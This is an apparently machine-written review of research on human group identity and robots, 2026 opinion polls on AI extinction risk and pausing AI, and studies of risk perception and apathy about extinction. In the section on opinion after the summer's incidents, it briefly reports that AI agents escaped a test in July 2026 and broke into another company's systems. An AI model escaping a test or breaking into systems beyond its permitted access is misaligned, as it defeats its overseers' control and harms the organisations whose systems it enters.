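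Muzafer Sherif's Robbers Cave study is much weaker evidence than its fame suggests. It involved two groups of white, middle-class boys, and the staff created both the conflict and the problems that ended it. The psychologist Michael Billig argued in the 1970s that the staff were a third group with power over the other two. In *The Lost Boys* (2018), Gina Perry describes an earlier attempt that Sherif abandoned in 1953. The boys had made friends before he split them up, and they refused to turn on each other and began to suspect the adults. People who think a threat was staged may therefore unite against whoever they suspect of staging it. This is a problem for anyone who warns about AI and stands to gain from the warning.

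Samuel Gaertner, John Dovidio and their colleagues developed the common ingroup identity model, which explains such changes by how people sort themselves into groups. If members of two groups come to think of everyone as "we", they give former outsiders the favourable treatment they usually keep for their own group. In an experiment published in 1989, Gaertner and his colleagues brought together pairs of three-person groups. Some participants came to see all six people as one group, and they showed less bias because they liked the former outsiders more. Others came to see six separate individuals and also showed less bias, but mainly because they liked their former teammates less.

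People can adopt a common identity while keeping their old ones, for example as both Muslims and humans, and many may prefer this dual identity to giving up a group that matters to them. Researchers are still comparing the options. *Can Conversational AI loosen Us-Versus-Them Boundaries?* (2026) tests common, dual and separate identities as ways for a chatbot to encourage people to help immigrants. Supporters of a movement against dangerous AI could probably keep dual identities too, since they would need to work together on only one issue and could go on disagreeing about others.

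### Six studies of robots and prejudice

Jackson and colleagues tested whether seeing robots as outsiders could make people see all humans as one group. They report 3,312 participants across six studies in their abstract, but the samples in the individual studies add up to 3,022.

Study 1 was a survey of 181 paid online workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Those who were more anxious about robots were slightly less anxious about people of other races, religions, nationalities and sexual orientations (a correlation of −0.18). They were also a little more willing to live near such people and less hostile to immigrants. A survey like this can't show that fear of robots reduces prejudice. In the analysis that controlled for age, gender and conservatism, the researchers first subtracted each person's average answer from that person's answers, which can create negative correlations by itself.

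Study 2 was the news-article experiment mentioned earlier, with 323 participants. Readers of the worrying "here to stay" article were less anxious about other human groups than readers of the reassuring "fad" article, and objected to fewer of them as neighbours (both d = 0.22, where d is the difference in standard deviations). Both results only just reached statistical significance, and a third measure, hostility to immigrants, narrowly missed it (d = 0.19). Nobody read a neutral article, so the worrying article may have made people more tolerant, or the reassuring one may have made them less tolerant.

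For Study 3, the researchers registered their predictions in advance and recruited 599 people. Everyone rated how acceptable they would find members of the four human groups as a doctor, a manager, a politician, a military commander or their child's spouse. Half of them also rated "an advanced humanoid robot" for these roles, and they rated the human groups 7.7 points higher on a 100-point scale than the other half did. This is stronger statistical evidence than Study 2 provides. But participants may have found an immigrant more acceptable as their child's spouse only because they were comparing immigrants with a robot, without feeling any closer to immigrants.

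Study 4, also preregistered, measured discrimination in an imaginary community. Each of the 729 participants acted as its treasurer and divided $3,000 in bonuses among 30 workers, whose photographs and jobs they could see. When all the workers were human, participants gave Black workers $4.67 less than white workers on average. When the community also included robots, the gap fell to $1.29. The gap between white and Asian workers also shrank, but by too little to rule out chance. The money was hypothetical, and the robots lived and worked beside the humans with roughly equal status rather than threatening them.

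Studies 5 and 6 investigated the mechanism. In Study 5, 583 people wrote a few sentences about the growing robot workforce, an occasion when they had felt anxious, or their breakfast. They then sorted twelve human groups, including immigrants, Muslims and political extremists, into a box with themselves or a separate box. Those who had written about robots put about one more group in their own box than the others did, but they were no less prejudiced on any of the three measures. The authors suggest that the lack of difference in prejudice was due to chance, or that the sorting task distracted people from what they had written.

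In Study 6, 607 Americans, including many Black and Hispanic participants, showed how close they felt to humanity by choosing from pairs of circles that overlapped to different degrees, with one circle representing themselves and the other humanity. Half had first read that within a decade robots might be marrying people, taking human jobs and running for office. Those participants felt closer to humanity than the other half by about two-thirds of a step on a six-step scale, and they rated other human groups about 5 points higher out of 100. The effects were similar for white, Black and Hispanic participants. However, the text also asked readers to think about how they might feel about other humans as robots became more common, which gave them a strong hint about the expected answer.

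In both studies, people who identified more with humanity were less prejudiced, and the authors conclude that this identity explains the effect of robots on prejudice. That is plausible, but they randomly assigned who read the robot text, not how strongly people identified with humanity. Some other trait, such as general friendliness, could make people both identify more with humanity and be less prejudiced.

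Jackson and colleagues combined their studies and found a modest average effect (d = 0.26), with little sign that it depended on income or politics. They measured it minutes after mentioning the robots, so the studies don't show whether it would last until the next day. VICE's *Having Robot Co-Workers Will Make Us Less Racist, Researchers Think* quotes the sociologist Enakshi Dua, who objects that online surveys miss people without access to technology and that the study can't show how people would work through implicit biases. None of the six studies asked participants to give up anything to stop the robots, so they also don't show whether people who feel closer to humanity as a whole would help protect it from AI.

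### Evidence that automation divides people

Gamez-Djokic and Waytz (2020), in *Concerns About Automation and Negative Sentiment Toward Immigration*, reached the opposite conclusion from 12 studies with 31,581 participants. Seven of these used American and European surveys from 1986 to 2017. Throughout this period, people who worried more about automation had more negative attitudes to immigrants. The Association for Psychological Science's *Automation Fuels Anti-Immigration Fears. Time to Rethink How We Talk About It?* reports that the link remained after the researchers accounted for political ideology and other worries about jobs, such as inflation and companies moving work abroad. These studies are much better evidence of how the two attitudes are related in the population than a single survey of 181 people.

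Gamez-Djokic and Waytz also ran an experiment in which participants decided what percentage of each kind of worker a company should lay off. Some read that the company was restructuring, and others that it was replacing workers with new technology. Those who read about new technology chose to lay off a larger share of the immigrants.

The results of this layoff experiment and Jackson's wage game may differ largely because somebody had to lose in the layoff experiment. In the wage game, everyone in the imaginary community had a job and a basic salary, and the treasurer only handed out bonuses. Machines may make other humans seem more alike when there is enough for everyone, but make people protect their own group when there isn't. Stopping dangerous AI would also create losses to share out, such as abandoned investments and the loss of cheaper services that people had come to rely on. The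 layoff experiment may therefore be the better guide to what happens after people agree that something must be done.

Jackson and colleagues found a similar pattern outside the laboratory. In their data from 37 countries, those that automated fastest over 42 years also had the largest increases in open prejudice, partly because unemployment rose. They argue that the effect depends on whether people know that machines are taking jobs and on how they picture those machines. People see a humanoid robot on a production line as a member of another group, but they see a self-checkout till as a change in the economy, which makes other workers rivals for the remaining jobs.

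This account is reasonable, but its authors proposed it after seeing the conflicting results and did not test it. Research by the political scientist Baobao Zhang casts some doubt on the part about awareness. In three studies, according to Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019), she gave people evidence that automation threatened jobs far more than immigration or trade did, but their views on immigration and trade didn't change. So telling people what the real threat is may not be enough to stop them blaming one another.

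The response may also depend on whether the authorities seem to be in control. PsyPost describes an experiment in which participants saw highly capable robots and read an essay about society. One version described a society with strong laws ready for AI's ethical problems, and the other described a disordered society without adequate laws. Seeing capable robots made participants want stricter hierarchies at work only if they had read about the disordered society. A public that feared AI and distrusted its government might therefore prefer a strong leader to solidarity among equals.

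### Experiments closer to AI risk

AI in 2026 is mostly software without a body, so it's unclear whether people will see it as another group or as another machine. Wang and Peng (2023), in *AI Experience Predicts Identification with Humankind*, argue that people treat AI as an outgroup once it seems similar to humans and close to their level of ability. In samples of 806, 886 and 981 people, those with more hands-on experience of AI identified more strongly with humankind. In the largest sample, the link remained after Wang and Peng controlled for education, international experience and how threatening people found AI. A fourth study, of 177 people, found the link among both Easterners and Westerners.

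These are correlations, and people with a global outlook may simply be quicker to try new technology. But if AI does strengthen common human identity, Wang and Peng's results suggest that it can do so without frightening people. The people who identify most strongly with humanity would then include many keen users of AI, who may have little wish to restrict it.

Other recent experiments come closer to AI risk, but none makes AI a danger to everyone. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of online participants raced to develop a technology and chose between safe and unsafe development in each round. Participants could see their rival's progress, and falling behind led them to take more risks. The maximum risk of a setback was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, but only the player who took the risk bore it. The result helps explain why developers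 might neglect safety, but it can't show how the people around them would respond if those risks could kill them too. In *AI Persuasive Framing in Collective Dilemmas* (2026), the whole group faces the danger, but the danger is a fictional flood and AI's role is to persuade.

An experimenter could combine these designs. Players would pay to stop a project that might wipe out everyone's money at an unknown point, while some of them earned a share of its profits until then. Half the groups could first do a task that strengthened their common identity. Comparing the groups would show whether a common identity makes people pay more when the threshold is uncertain, and whether the players with shares in the project would pay too.

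These laboratory experiments couldn't reproduce a threat that happens only once. Barrett and Dannenberg's students played five practice rounds before the game that counted. *Co-evolution of behaviour and beliefs in social dilemmas* analyses longer experiments in Spain, in which groups of six faced a new collective risk every day for 28 days. A group that failed could lose only that day's earnings, and its members could try again the next day.

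## Opinion polls on who sees the threat and how much it matters to them

Experimenters tell players in a collective-risk game about the danger, but members of the public may not see a danger from AI. In 2026 polls asking Americans whether AI might wipe out humanity, the share who saw a danger ranged from about a quarter to almost three-quarters.

The lowest figure comes from a June poll by the magazine The Argument. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports that 27 per cent of registered voters thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct. *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reports that 63 per cent saw at least a moderate risk in a September poll by the research firm Public First for the news outlet Politico. The highest figure came later that month, when the Quinnipiac University Poll found 73 per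 cent concerned about human survival. An October poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, reported by The Pulse of NH, also asked about extinction. Earlier in the year, YouGov had asked about "a technology" without naming AI.

Other September polls asked about harm short of extinction. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* covers a Reuters/Ipsos poll. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans worried AI models would act on their own to harm people. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) describes a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC (AP-NORC).

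| Poll | Dates in 2026 and sample | Question, as reported | Answer | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | 18 February–1 March; 2,177 adult citizens | How concerned are you that a technology will cause the end of the human race? | 41% very or somewhat concerned | YouGov |
| The Argument | 29 May–3 June; 3,008 registered voters | Is humanity likely to go extinct because of AI? | 27% likely | Jain |
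| Politico/Public First | 13–15 September; 2,064 adults | How great is the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity? | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate | The Express Tribune |
| Reuters/Ipsos | Four days to 20 September; 1,277 adults | Have AI companies gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society? | 73% worry that they have not | The Straits Times |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September; adults | Is AI developing too fast, too slow or about right? | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow | Los Angeles Times |
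| Quinnipiac | Published 30 September; adults | How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival? | 38% very, 35% somewhat concerned | Quinnipiac University Poll |
| ABC/Post/Ipsos | 9–13 October; 2,545 adults | How high is the risk of human extinction due to the growth of AI? | 33% high risk | The Pulse of NH |

### How wording changes the numbers

Much of the spread comes from differences between the questions. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in twenty wouldn't call it likely, but could reasonably be very concerned, because concern also reflects how bad the outcome would be. "Moderate risk" falls between the two and is an easy choice for undecided people. Quinnipiac also asked about a vaguer event, since AI could threaten human survival without ending it.

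The polls differ much less in the share of people giving the firmest answers, which was 27 per cent in The Argument's poll, 33 per cent in ABC's, 37 per cent in Politico's (combining "almost certain" and "significant") and 38 per cent in Quinnipiac's ("very concerned"). So about a third of Americans say they see a serious danger of extinction, and another quarter to a third are uneasy about it.

Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organisation, asked 2,407 American adults for the percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. It estimated that the average answer among all American adults was 26 per cent, the median 15 per cent and the most common answer about 1 per cent. A minority who gave very high figures pulled up the average. In an earlier survey that offered verbal options instead, the organisation estimated that 66 per cent of adults thought extinction from AI "not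 at all likely". Many people who choose that phrase would apparently still give a figure above zero if asked for one.

Some respondents also say yes to almost any danger a pollster mentions. In April 2023 YouGov asked 1,000 adult citizens about nine possible causes of human extinction. AI came fifth, with 46 per cent at least somewhat concerned, behind nuclear weapons and world war (66 per cent each), a pandemic (53) and climate change (52). But 25 per cent were concerned about an alien invasion, and one in ten were concerned about all nine. Before the pollsters named any causes, only 43 per cent had said they were concerned about human extinction in general. That is hard to reconcile with the 66 per cent for nuclear weapons, because anyone worried that nuclear weapons will cause human extinction should also be worried about extinction in general. Naming a vivid cause seems to create some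 of the concern that polls record.

Rankings of fears can mislead too. Chapman University surveys Americans every year about what frightens them, and Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) reports that AI harming the political process came third and AI hurting the economy seventh. Gazzetta.gr's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους* reports that AI harming politics frightened 51.9 per cent of the 1,221 respondents, and a loved one becoming seriously ill frightened 51.8 per cent. That difference is too small to support the conclusion in Tangermann's *Americans Are Officially More Scared of AI* (2026) that people fear AI more than a loved one's serious illness. The survey had never asked specifically about AI before, so AI's first appearance in the top ten doesn't show that fear of it has grown.

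Many people have no settled opinion. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 39 per cent said AI was having a negative effect on society and 11 per cent a positive one, while the other half were unsure or didn't answer. But in ABC's poll, almost everyone called AI either good or bad for society. Campaigners on either side could probably still win over a large part of the public.

### Worry and issue priority

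The Argument also asked voters for their two most important issues, and 6 per cent named AI. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but didn't name AI, so only about 2 per cent thought extinction likely and named AI. They made up about 7 per cent of those who thought extinction likely. Among everyone else, 5 or 6 per cent named AI, and rounding could account for the difference. Most of the voters who named AI didn't think extinction likely, and were presumably concerned about jobs, data centres or something else.

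In this poll, people who expected extinction ranked AI almost the same as everyone else did, which is stronger evidence of a gap than the two headline figures alone. It gives campaigners little reason to hope that convincing more people of the danger would raise AI's priority. Jain and his colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs argue that the danger stays theoretical for voters as long as they don't see its effects in their own lives.

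But a top-two question is a strict test, because an issue has to beat almost every other. Before the midterm elections of November 2026, Gallup instead asked 1,057 registered voters how important each of 11 issues was to their vote. UA.News' *Gallup names top US voter concerns ahead of midterm elections* reports that 50 per cent called the economy extremely important, and 50 per cent said the same of healthcare. Climate change came last, but 29 per cent still called it extremely important. Far more than 6 per cent would probably say the same of AI if asked this way. Voters can therefore rank AI low and still care about it, though the low rank does suggest that they would put their other concerns first if the two conflicted.

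### Opinion after the summer's incidents

Jain expected opinion to move quickly once the danger became real. He compared AI with abortion, where polls understated how badly the end of Roe v. Wade would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court overturned it. Yank-Jacobs feared that AI would become a higher priority only after a crisis. In July 2026 AI agents from OpenAI escaped a test and broke into another company's systems, and more revelations and warnings followed. In the September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69 per cent of respondents said they had followed the news of AI companies calling for a slowdown.

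Polls before the midterms differ on how much AI matters to voters. A September Emerson poll placed AI regulation surprisingly high, just behind immigration and gasoline prices, according to UA.News' *War with Iran ranks among key US midterm issues*. But when Pew Research Center let voters name an issue in their own words, government ethics came second to the economy with 9 per cent, so AI can't have had more than that. People may pick AI from a list without thinking of it unprompted. An AP-NORC survey also put the economy and living costs well ahead of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026). Hartig (2026), in *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters*, and Saad (2026), in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*, likewise report that the economy ranked first.

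These questions differ from The Argument's, so a modest rise since June is still possible, but they do rule out a jump like the one that followed the attacks of 11 September 2001. GZERO Media's *Terrorism fades as Americans’ top concern* (2026) reports that 46 per cent of Americans named terrorism as the country's top problem a month after the attacks. The comparison is slightly imperfect, since the computer break-ins of 2026 were nothing like a mass killing. Even the concern about terrorism faded, and by August 2026 less than 1 per cent named it as the top problem.

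Worry changed little over the summer. The best comparison comes from Quinnipiac, which asked in both March and September whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives. In September 53 per cent expected more harm, almost the same as in March. Reuters and Ipsos found that the share who saw a negative effect on society rose from 36 per cent in August to 39 per cent in September, but the poll had a margin of error of three points, so the rise could be chance.

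Polls on the speed of AI development show a similar pattern. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found that 63 per cent of Americans held that view in February. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports 71 per cent from an Economist/YouGov poll in May, and AP-NORC found 64 per cent in late September. The three pollsters asked different questions, so their results can't establish a precise trend, but a large rise after July should have shown up.

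One reason may be that Americans disliked AI before the incidents. In an NBC News poll that ended on 3 March, 57 per cent of registered voters thought AI's drawbacks outweighed its benefits, and 34 per cent thought the opposite, as The Washington Times (2026) reported. The break-ins may have confirmed what the majority already thought.

The longer trend is less clear. The Hill's *Most in new survey say AI could threaten humanity* reports that 54 per cent of Americans told Quinnipiac in 2023 that AI would threaten humanity, while 31 per cent thought it would help. The 73 per cent of 2026 is not directly comparable, because Quinnipiac had changed the question from what AI would do to how concerned people were. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans want to feel in control of AI* reports that the share of people who say AI makes them feel worried fell over three years but remains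 around four in ten.

### Stopping, slowing or continuing

Americans broadly agree that AI development should slow down, but far fewer want it to stop. When Quinnipiac offered four options, 47 per cent chose to slow down and 30 per cent chose to stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated. CBS also found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55 per cent thought a slowdown would be good and 13 per cent thought it would be bad.

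Support for a pause looks higher when pollsters don't offer the choice of slowing down. In Politico's poll, 48 per cent agreed that AI is "good enough" and that developers should pause to reduce the risks, while 31 per cent wanted development to continue for its benefits. The Future of Life Institute's *Advanced AI Survey Analysis* (2025) reports that just under two-thirds of Americans supported an immediate pause until developers prove that advanced AI is safe. The institute campaigns on AI risk, so it had an interest in a high number. Common Dreams reports that more than two-thirds of voters in a September 2026 poll by Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, backed a proposal in Congress to pause advanced AI until rules are in place and to ban superintelligence.

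The arguments in a poll question seem to affect support for a pause less than the answer options do. In its 2023 poll, YouGov randomly gave respondents one of three questions about a six-month pause. The plain version got 57 per cent support, a version that mentioned technology leaders' fears got 61 per cent, and one that added the critics' reply got 60 per cent. So the difference between 30 and 67 per cent probably comes less from persuasive wording than from the alternatives to a pause that people are offered. Many would choose a pause over carrying on as before, but would prefer something milder. A movement for a complete halt could therefore lose much of its apparent support once a government offered new safety rules instead.

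Such rules have very broad support. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86 per cent supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. Most people still favour caution when pollsters mention rivalry with China. Fox News found in December 2025 that eight in ten voters preferred a careful approach, while two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. When Reuters and Ipsos offered a similar choice between safety and staying ahead, 73 per cent chose safety.

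In Politico's poll, 63 per cent of respondents saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, but only 48 per cent supported a pause. Even if every supporter of a pause saw that risk, at least 15 per cent of all respondents saw it but didn't support a pause. They may think that the benefits are worth the risk, that a pause wouldn't work or that it would let another country take the lead.

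### Divisions by party

Democrats and Republicans differ less about the danger than about what to do about it. Blaze Media's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) reports Politico's results by 2024 presidential vote. Among both Donald Trump's and Kamala Harris's voters, 17 per cent thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. Both groups also preferred a pause to continuing, Harris voters by 30 points and Trump voters by only 4.

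Other polls extend the comparison. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026) reports a survey of 1,330 citizens in February and March, and *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (Pointer, 2026) gives AP-NORC's results by party. In the table below, Politico's rows compare Harris and Trump voters, and the other rows compare people by party.

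| Statement | Democrats (%) | Republicans (%) | Gap in points | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI will almost certainly destroy humanity | 17 | 17 | 0 | Blaze Media |
| There is at least a moderate risk that it will | 70 | 60 | 10 | The Express Tribune |
| AI development should pause | 58 | 44 | 14 | The Express Tribune |
| There is a high risk of extinction | 40 | 24 | 16 | The Pulse of NH |
| AI is developing too fast | 76 | 54 | 22 | Pointer |
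| The government has done too little to regulate AI | 77 | 53 | 24 | Annenberg Public Policy Center |
| Harris would have handled AI regulation better than Trump | 73 | 8 | 65 | Annenberg Public Policy Center |

The gap between the parties becomes huge only when the question names politicians. Even then, the gap on AI was the smallest of any issue the Annenberg Center tested, while the gaps on immigration, inflation and the economy were 75 or 76 points. More than half of Republicans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, although their party held the presidency and had taken a hands-off approach.

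Republicans are also divided among themselves over Trump's handling of AI. In ABC's October poll, 80 per cent of those who identified with his MAGA movement approved of it, while other Republicans split almost evenly. In the same poll, 26 per cent of respondents trusted the Democrats more on AI, 19 per cent trusted the Republicans more, and 49 per cent trusted neither. Given these figures, a cross-party movement is still possible, but so is a partisan fight if one party adopts the issue.

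### Age, sex and use of AI

Younger adults are generally more worried. In YouGov's 2023 poll, 60 per cent of people under 30 were concerned about AI ending humanity, twice the share among those 65 and over. This was partly because young people worried more about extinction of any kind. The age gap in worry about the pace of AI was smaller in 2026, at 70 per cent of people under 30 against 60 per cent of those aged 60 or older (Pointer). Young adults have also quickly become more negative about AI. Gallup (2026) found that 47 per cent of those aged 18 to 29 thought AI did more harm than good, up from 36 per cent a year earlier.

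In 2023, by contrast, Rethink Priorities asked whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. A majority in every age group agreed, but people aged 18 to 24 disagreed most often. Young people may have been more frightened of AI and more willing to dispute a statement signed by prominent figures in the industry.

In the Fox News poll, women were more likely than men to prefer a slower pace, and mothers were more likely than fathers, although majorities of every group urged caution. Politico found concern about extinction among both men and women.

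The link between using AI and fearing it seems to have reversed. In 2023, YouGov found that 63 per cent of people who used AI tools at least somewhat often were concerned about extinction, compared with 37 per cent of those who never used them. In Chapman's survey of April 2026, 46 per cent of weekly AI users feared that it would harm politics, compared with 55 per cent of those who never used it. The two surveys asked about different dangers, so the reversal may not be real. If it is, the most likely reason is that different people use AI now. The users of early 2023 were probably younger and had read more about the technology, whereas by 2026 most adults had tried it. A frequent user may also have more to lose from restrictions and so prefer to believe they aren't needed.

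People who have worked in technology are about as worried as the public overall. In YouGov's 2026 survey, 43 per cent of them were concerned that a technology would end the human race, compared with 41 per cent of all respondents.

### Different dangers and little trust

People who agree that AI is dangerous often have different dangers in mind. When Quinnipiac asked respondents which worried them more, 52 per cent chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33 per cent chose AI agents acting on their own. In ABC's poll, 73 per cent saw a high risk that AI would hack secure systems, 65 per cent that many jobs would disappear and 62 per cent that people would lose the ability to make their own decisions. Only 33 per cent saw a high risk of extinction. The Foundation for American Innovation found that voters worried more about economic disruption than about AI escaping human control.

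These fears can lead to different demands. Someone who mainly fears criminals may be satisfied if companies check who uses their most powerful systems. Those checks would do nothing about an AI system that acts against everyone's wishes, so someone who fears such a system may want companies to stop building it. A worker who fears unemployment might object even to an AI system that always obeys people. People with different fears can still sometimes support the same policy. In AP-NORC's poll, about eight in ten adults said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, and almost as many said the same about protecting workers.

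People would still have to agree on whom to put in charge. Quinnipiac found that 74 per cent of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45 per cent who had none. Even so, about half of Politico's respondents thought that AI leaders who warn of human extinction really believe it, while 26 per cent thought the warnings were marketing.

The government inspires little more confidence. Chapman's respondents feared corrupt officials more than anything else, including AI and another world war. In the Fox News poll, 28 per cent of voters wanted the technology industry to oversee AI, 26 per cent state governments, 24 per cent Congress and only 11 per cent the president. But most people in the Reuters/Ipsos poll wanted federal officials to play a major role in setting safety standards. Regulation therefore has wide support, but a government that tried to enforce a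 halt would need obedience from a public that widely suspects it of corruption.

Distrust of human leaders could make some people more willing to let machines decide, but few Americans seem to want this. In Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge*, 72 per cent of American adults had used a major AI tool, but fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final decision without human supervision on matters such as hiring, loans or parole. Accepting rule by AI would be a much bigger step, so support for it is probably lower still. But respondents were asked about AI as they know it today, so the poll doesn't show what people would choose if AI had a long record of making better decisions than humans, or if they thought resistance had already failed.

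### Opinion outside the United States

Politico's September poll covered 12,407 adults in six countries. The Russian news site 72news.ru lists 50.8 per cent for Britain, 50.2 for Canada, 48.3 for France, 47.7 for the United States and 45.1 for Germany. These are almost certainly the shares who wanted a pause, since the American figure matches the 48 per cent of Americans who did, although the site describes them as the shares who see a risk from AI. Spain was the least worried of the six, with 39.8 per cent in favour of continuing.

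Support for a pause differs between Britain, Canada, France and the United States by barely more than chance would produce in samples of that size. The American public supports a pause about as much as the Canadian and French publics do, even though the United States is home to several of the leading AI companies and has more to lose from one. Nine months earlier, *UK Compass* had found that hardly anyone in Britain ranked AI among the issues that mattered most, so Britain's small lead over the other countries is little evidence of how hard its citizens would push for a pause.

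All six countries are wealthy Western democracies. Their polls don't show what people think in China, where the political system and the news are different, or in India and poorer countries, where people may expect more from AI in medicine and education because they have less of both. An American who feared that China would keep developing AI could reasonably oppose a pause even if most people in the six countries wanted one.

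## Psychological research on why concern often leads to no action

Many people who say they worry about AI rank it far below other problems. Psychologists have two broad explanations for a gap like this. One is apathy, where people know about the danger but feel little about it or see no point in acting. The other is distraction, where people would act if something else didn't hold their attention. A reminder might move distracted people but is less likely to move apathetic people, who have already heard the warning and not acted.

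### How AI feels as a danger

Paul Slovic's *Perception of risk* (1987) is the best-known account of why some dangers frighten people more than others. Slovic and his colleagues had asked people to rate dozens of hazards, and most of the ratings reflected two dimensions, dread and unfamiliarity. Dread is high for hazards that seem uncontrollable, deadly and capable of killing many people at once. Unfamiliarity is high for hazards that are new, hard to observe, slow to do harm and poorly understood by scientists. Nuclear power scored high on both and bicycles low on both. People wanted the strictest regulation for the hazards they dreaded most.

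AI is unfamiliar in this sense because it is new and even its makers disagree about what it will do. How much people dread it probably depends on which AI they picture. A chatbot that helps with homework is useful and easy to close, while an AI system that could end humanity is about as dreadful as a hazard can be. People can believe in both, but they encounter only the chatbot in daily life.

The two dimensions may be too simple. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2024), in *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception*, collected ratings of 1,004 sources of risk, including AI, on nine scales of this kind. One main dimension, close to dread, correlated at 0.82 with how risky people found each source. Newness and lack of knowledge did not form a clearly separate second dimension.

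Researchers also disagree about how much such ratings explain. In Hussain and colleagues' data, the nine scales accounted for 82 per cent of the variation in perceived risk, while *Myths of the Psychometric Paradigm and how they can misinform risk communication* argues that the approach leaves most of the variation unexplained. Both claims could be right, because Hussain and colleagues predicted the average rating of each hazard. The scales may explain why people on average fear nuclear power more than bicycles without explaining why one person fears AI and another doesn't.

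Dread alone doesn't make people act. *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of nuclear war, which people dread but consider fairly unlikely. Usefulness also makes a technology seem safer. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) describes this pattern across several technologies and finds that the public gives AI's risks about half the weight of its benefits when judging its overall value.

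People may also think of AI as a danger to someone else. *Substance or Spectacle?*, which uses American survey data from the Pew Research Center, finds that nearly three in four workers were concerned about AI's effect on workers generally, but only one in three were concerned for themselves. Heavy users of AI were more likely to apply the general worry to their own jobs. Some people may even think of extinction as a danger to others but not to themselves.

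### Large numbers and the badness of extinction

Psychic numbing is the tendency of people's feelings to grow much more slowly than the number of victims, or to stop growing. In *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues (1997) asked people how many lives a medical institute would have to save from a disease to deserve a $10 million grant. The median answer was 9,000 when the disease killed 15,000 people a year, and about eleven times as many, 100,000, when it killed 290,000.

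These people apparently paid attention to both numbers and proportions, though, since they asked for more lives to be saved but a smaller share of the victims (about a third instead of 60 per cent). Anyone who thinks partly in proportions should take extinction very seriously, because the proportion is 100 per cent.

A related claim is that people respond more strongly to one identified victim than to statistics. In an experiment by Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007), participants who read about a hungry girl in Mali gave an average of $2.38 out of $5, while those who read figures about millions of hungry people gave $1.14. But a 2023 replication with about 1,000 people and hypothetical donations found no difference. All of these studies concern distant strangers, whereas people who imagine extinction have to include themselves and their families among the victims.

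In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked participants to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of people, and one that kills everyone. Most ranked them in that order. These participants then said which difference was greater, the one between no catastrophe and 80 per cent dead or the one between 80 per cent dead and extinction. Choosing the second implies that extinction is uniquely bad, much worse than a disaster from which humanity could recover. The philosopher Derek Parfit, who devised the original thought experiment, chose the second and expected most people to choose the first.

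He was right about most people. Other participants answered altered versions of the question, and more of them found extinction uniquely bad.

| Version of the question | British adults | American adults | Oxford students | People devoted to reducing existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 23 | 19 | 37 | 86 |
| The victims are zebras | 44 | 35 | – | – |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47 | 29 | – | – |
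| Reminder to consider the long-term future | 50 | 39 | – | – |
| Survivors would go on to a very long, utopian future | 77 | 67 | 77 | 95 |

Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the victims' suffering and death and overlook the lost future unless it is mentioned. The zebra and sterility versions reduce the immediate human suffering, and the last two prompt people to think about the future. The sterility result is the weakest, because the difference among Americans was small enough to be due to chance.

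These judgments may help explain why society spends little on preventing extinction, but they don't explain why someone would ignore a threat to her own life. A person who finds the death of 80 per cent of humanity nearly as bad as extinction has strong reason to prevent both. The utopian version is relevant to AI because AI developers promise a future without disease or poverty. Someone who believes them has more to lose from both extinction and a ban.

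The best evidence on apathy comes from *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026). The median estimate of the chance of human extinction this century, from any cause, was 5 per cent among American participants and 15 per cent among Chinese participants. Americans said the chance would have to be 30 per cent before preventing extinction should be society's highest priority, and Chinese participants said 40 per cent. When another group of Americans ranked eight issues, preventing extinction came sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, but ahead of transport and car crashes.

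The researchers then tried to change these priorities in two experiments. In one, half of 1,000 participants first considered a risk that would kill everyone in a city of a million people. This lowered the median chance of extinction they required before making it the top priority from 20 to 9.5 per cent, but did not change how they divided limited resources between extinction and current problems. In the other experiment, participants spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to multiply the probability of a harm by its size. Their priorities did not change either, and their median estimate of the chance of extinction fell from 12 to 5 per cent.

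Distraction can't explain these results, because the question everyone answered mentioned extinction. Coleman and colleagues suggest that people's priorities are relatively fixed, but even if arguments about probability don't change them, they don't seem very fixed across the two experiments. Untrained participants in the first leaned towards preventing extinction (0.54 on a scale from −3 to 3), while the equivalent group in the second leaned towards current problems (−0.68), though the surveys were similar and both groups were recruited through the same website, two months apart.

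### Competition for attention

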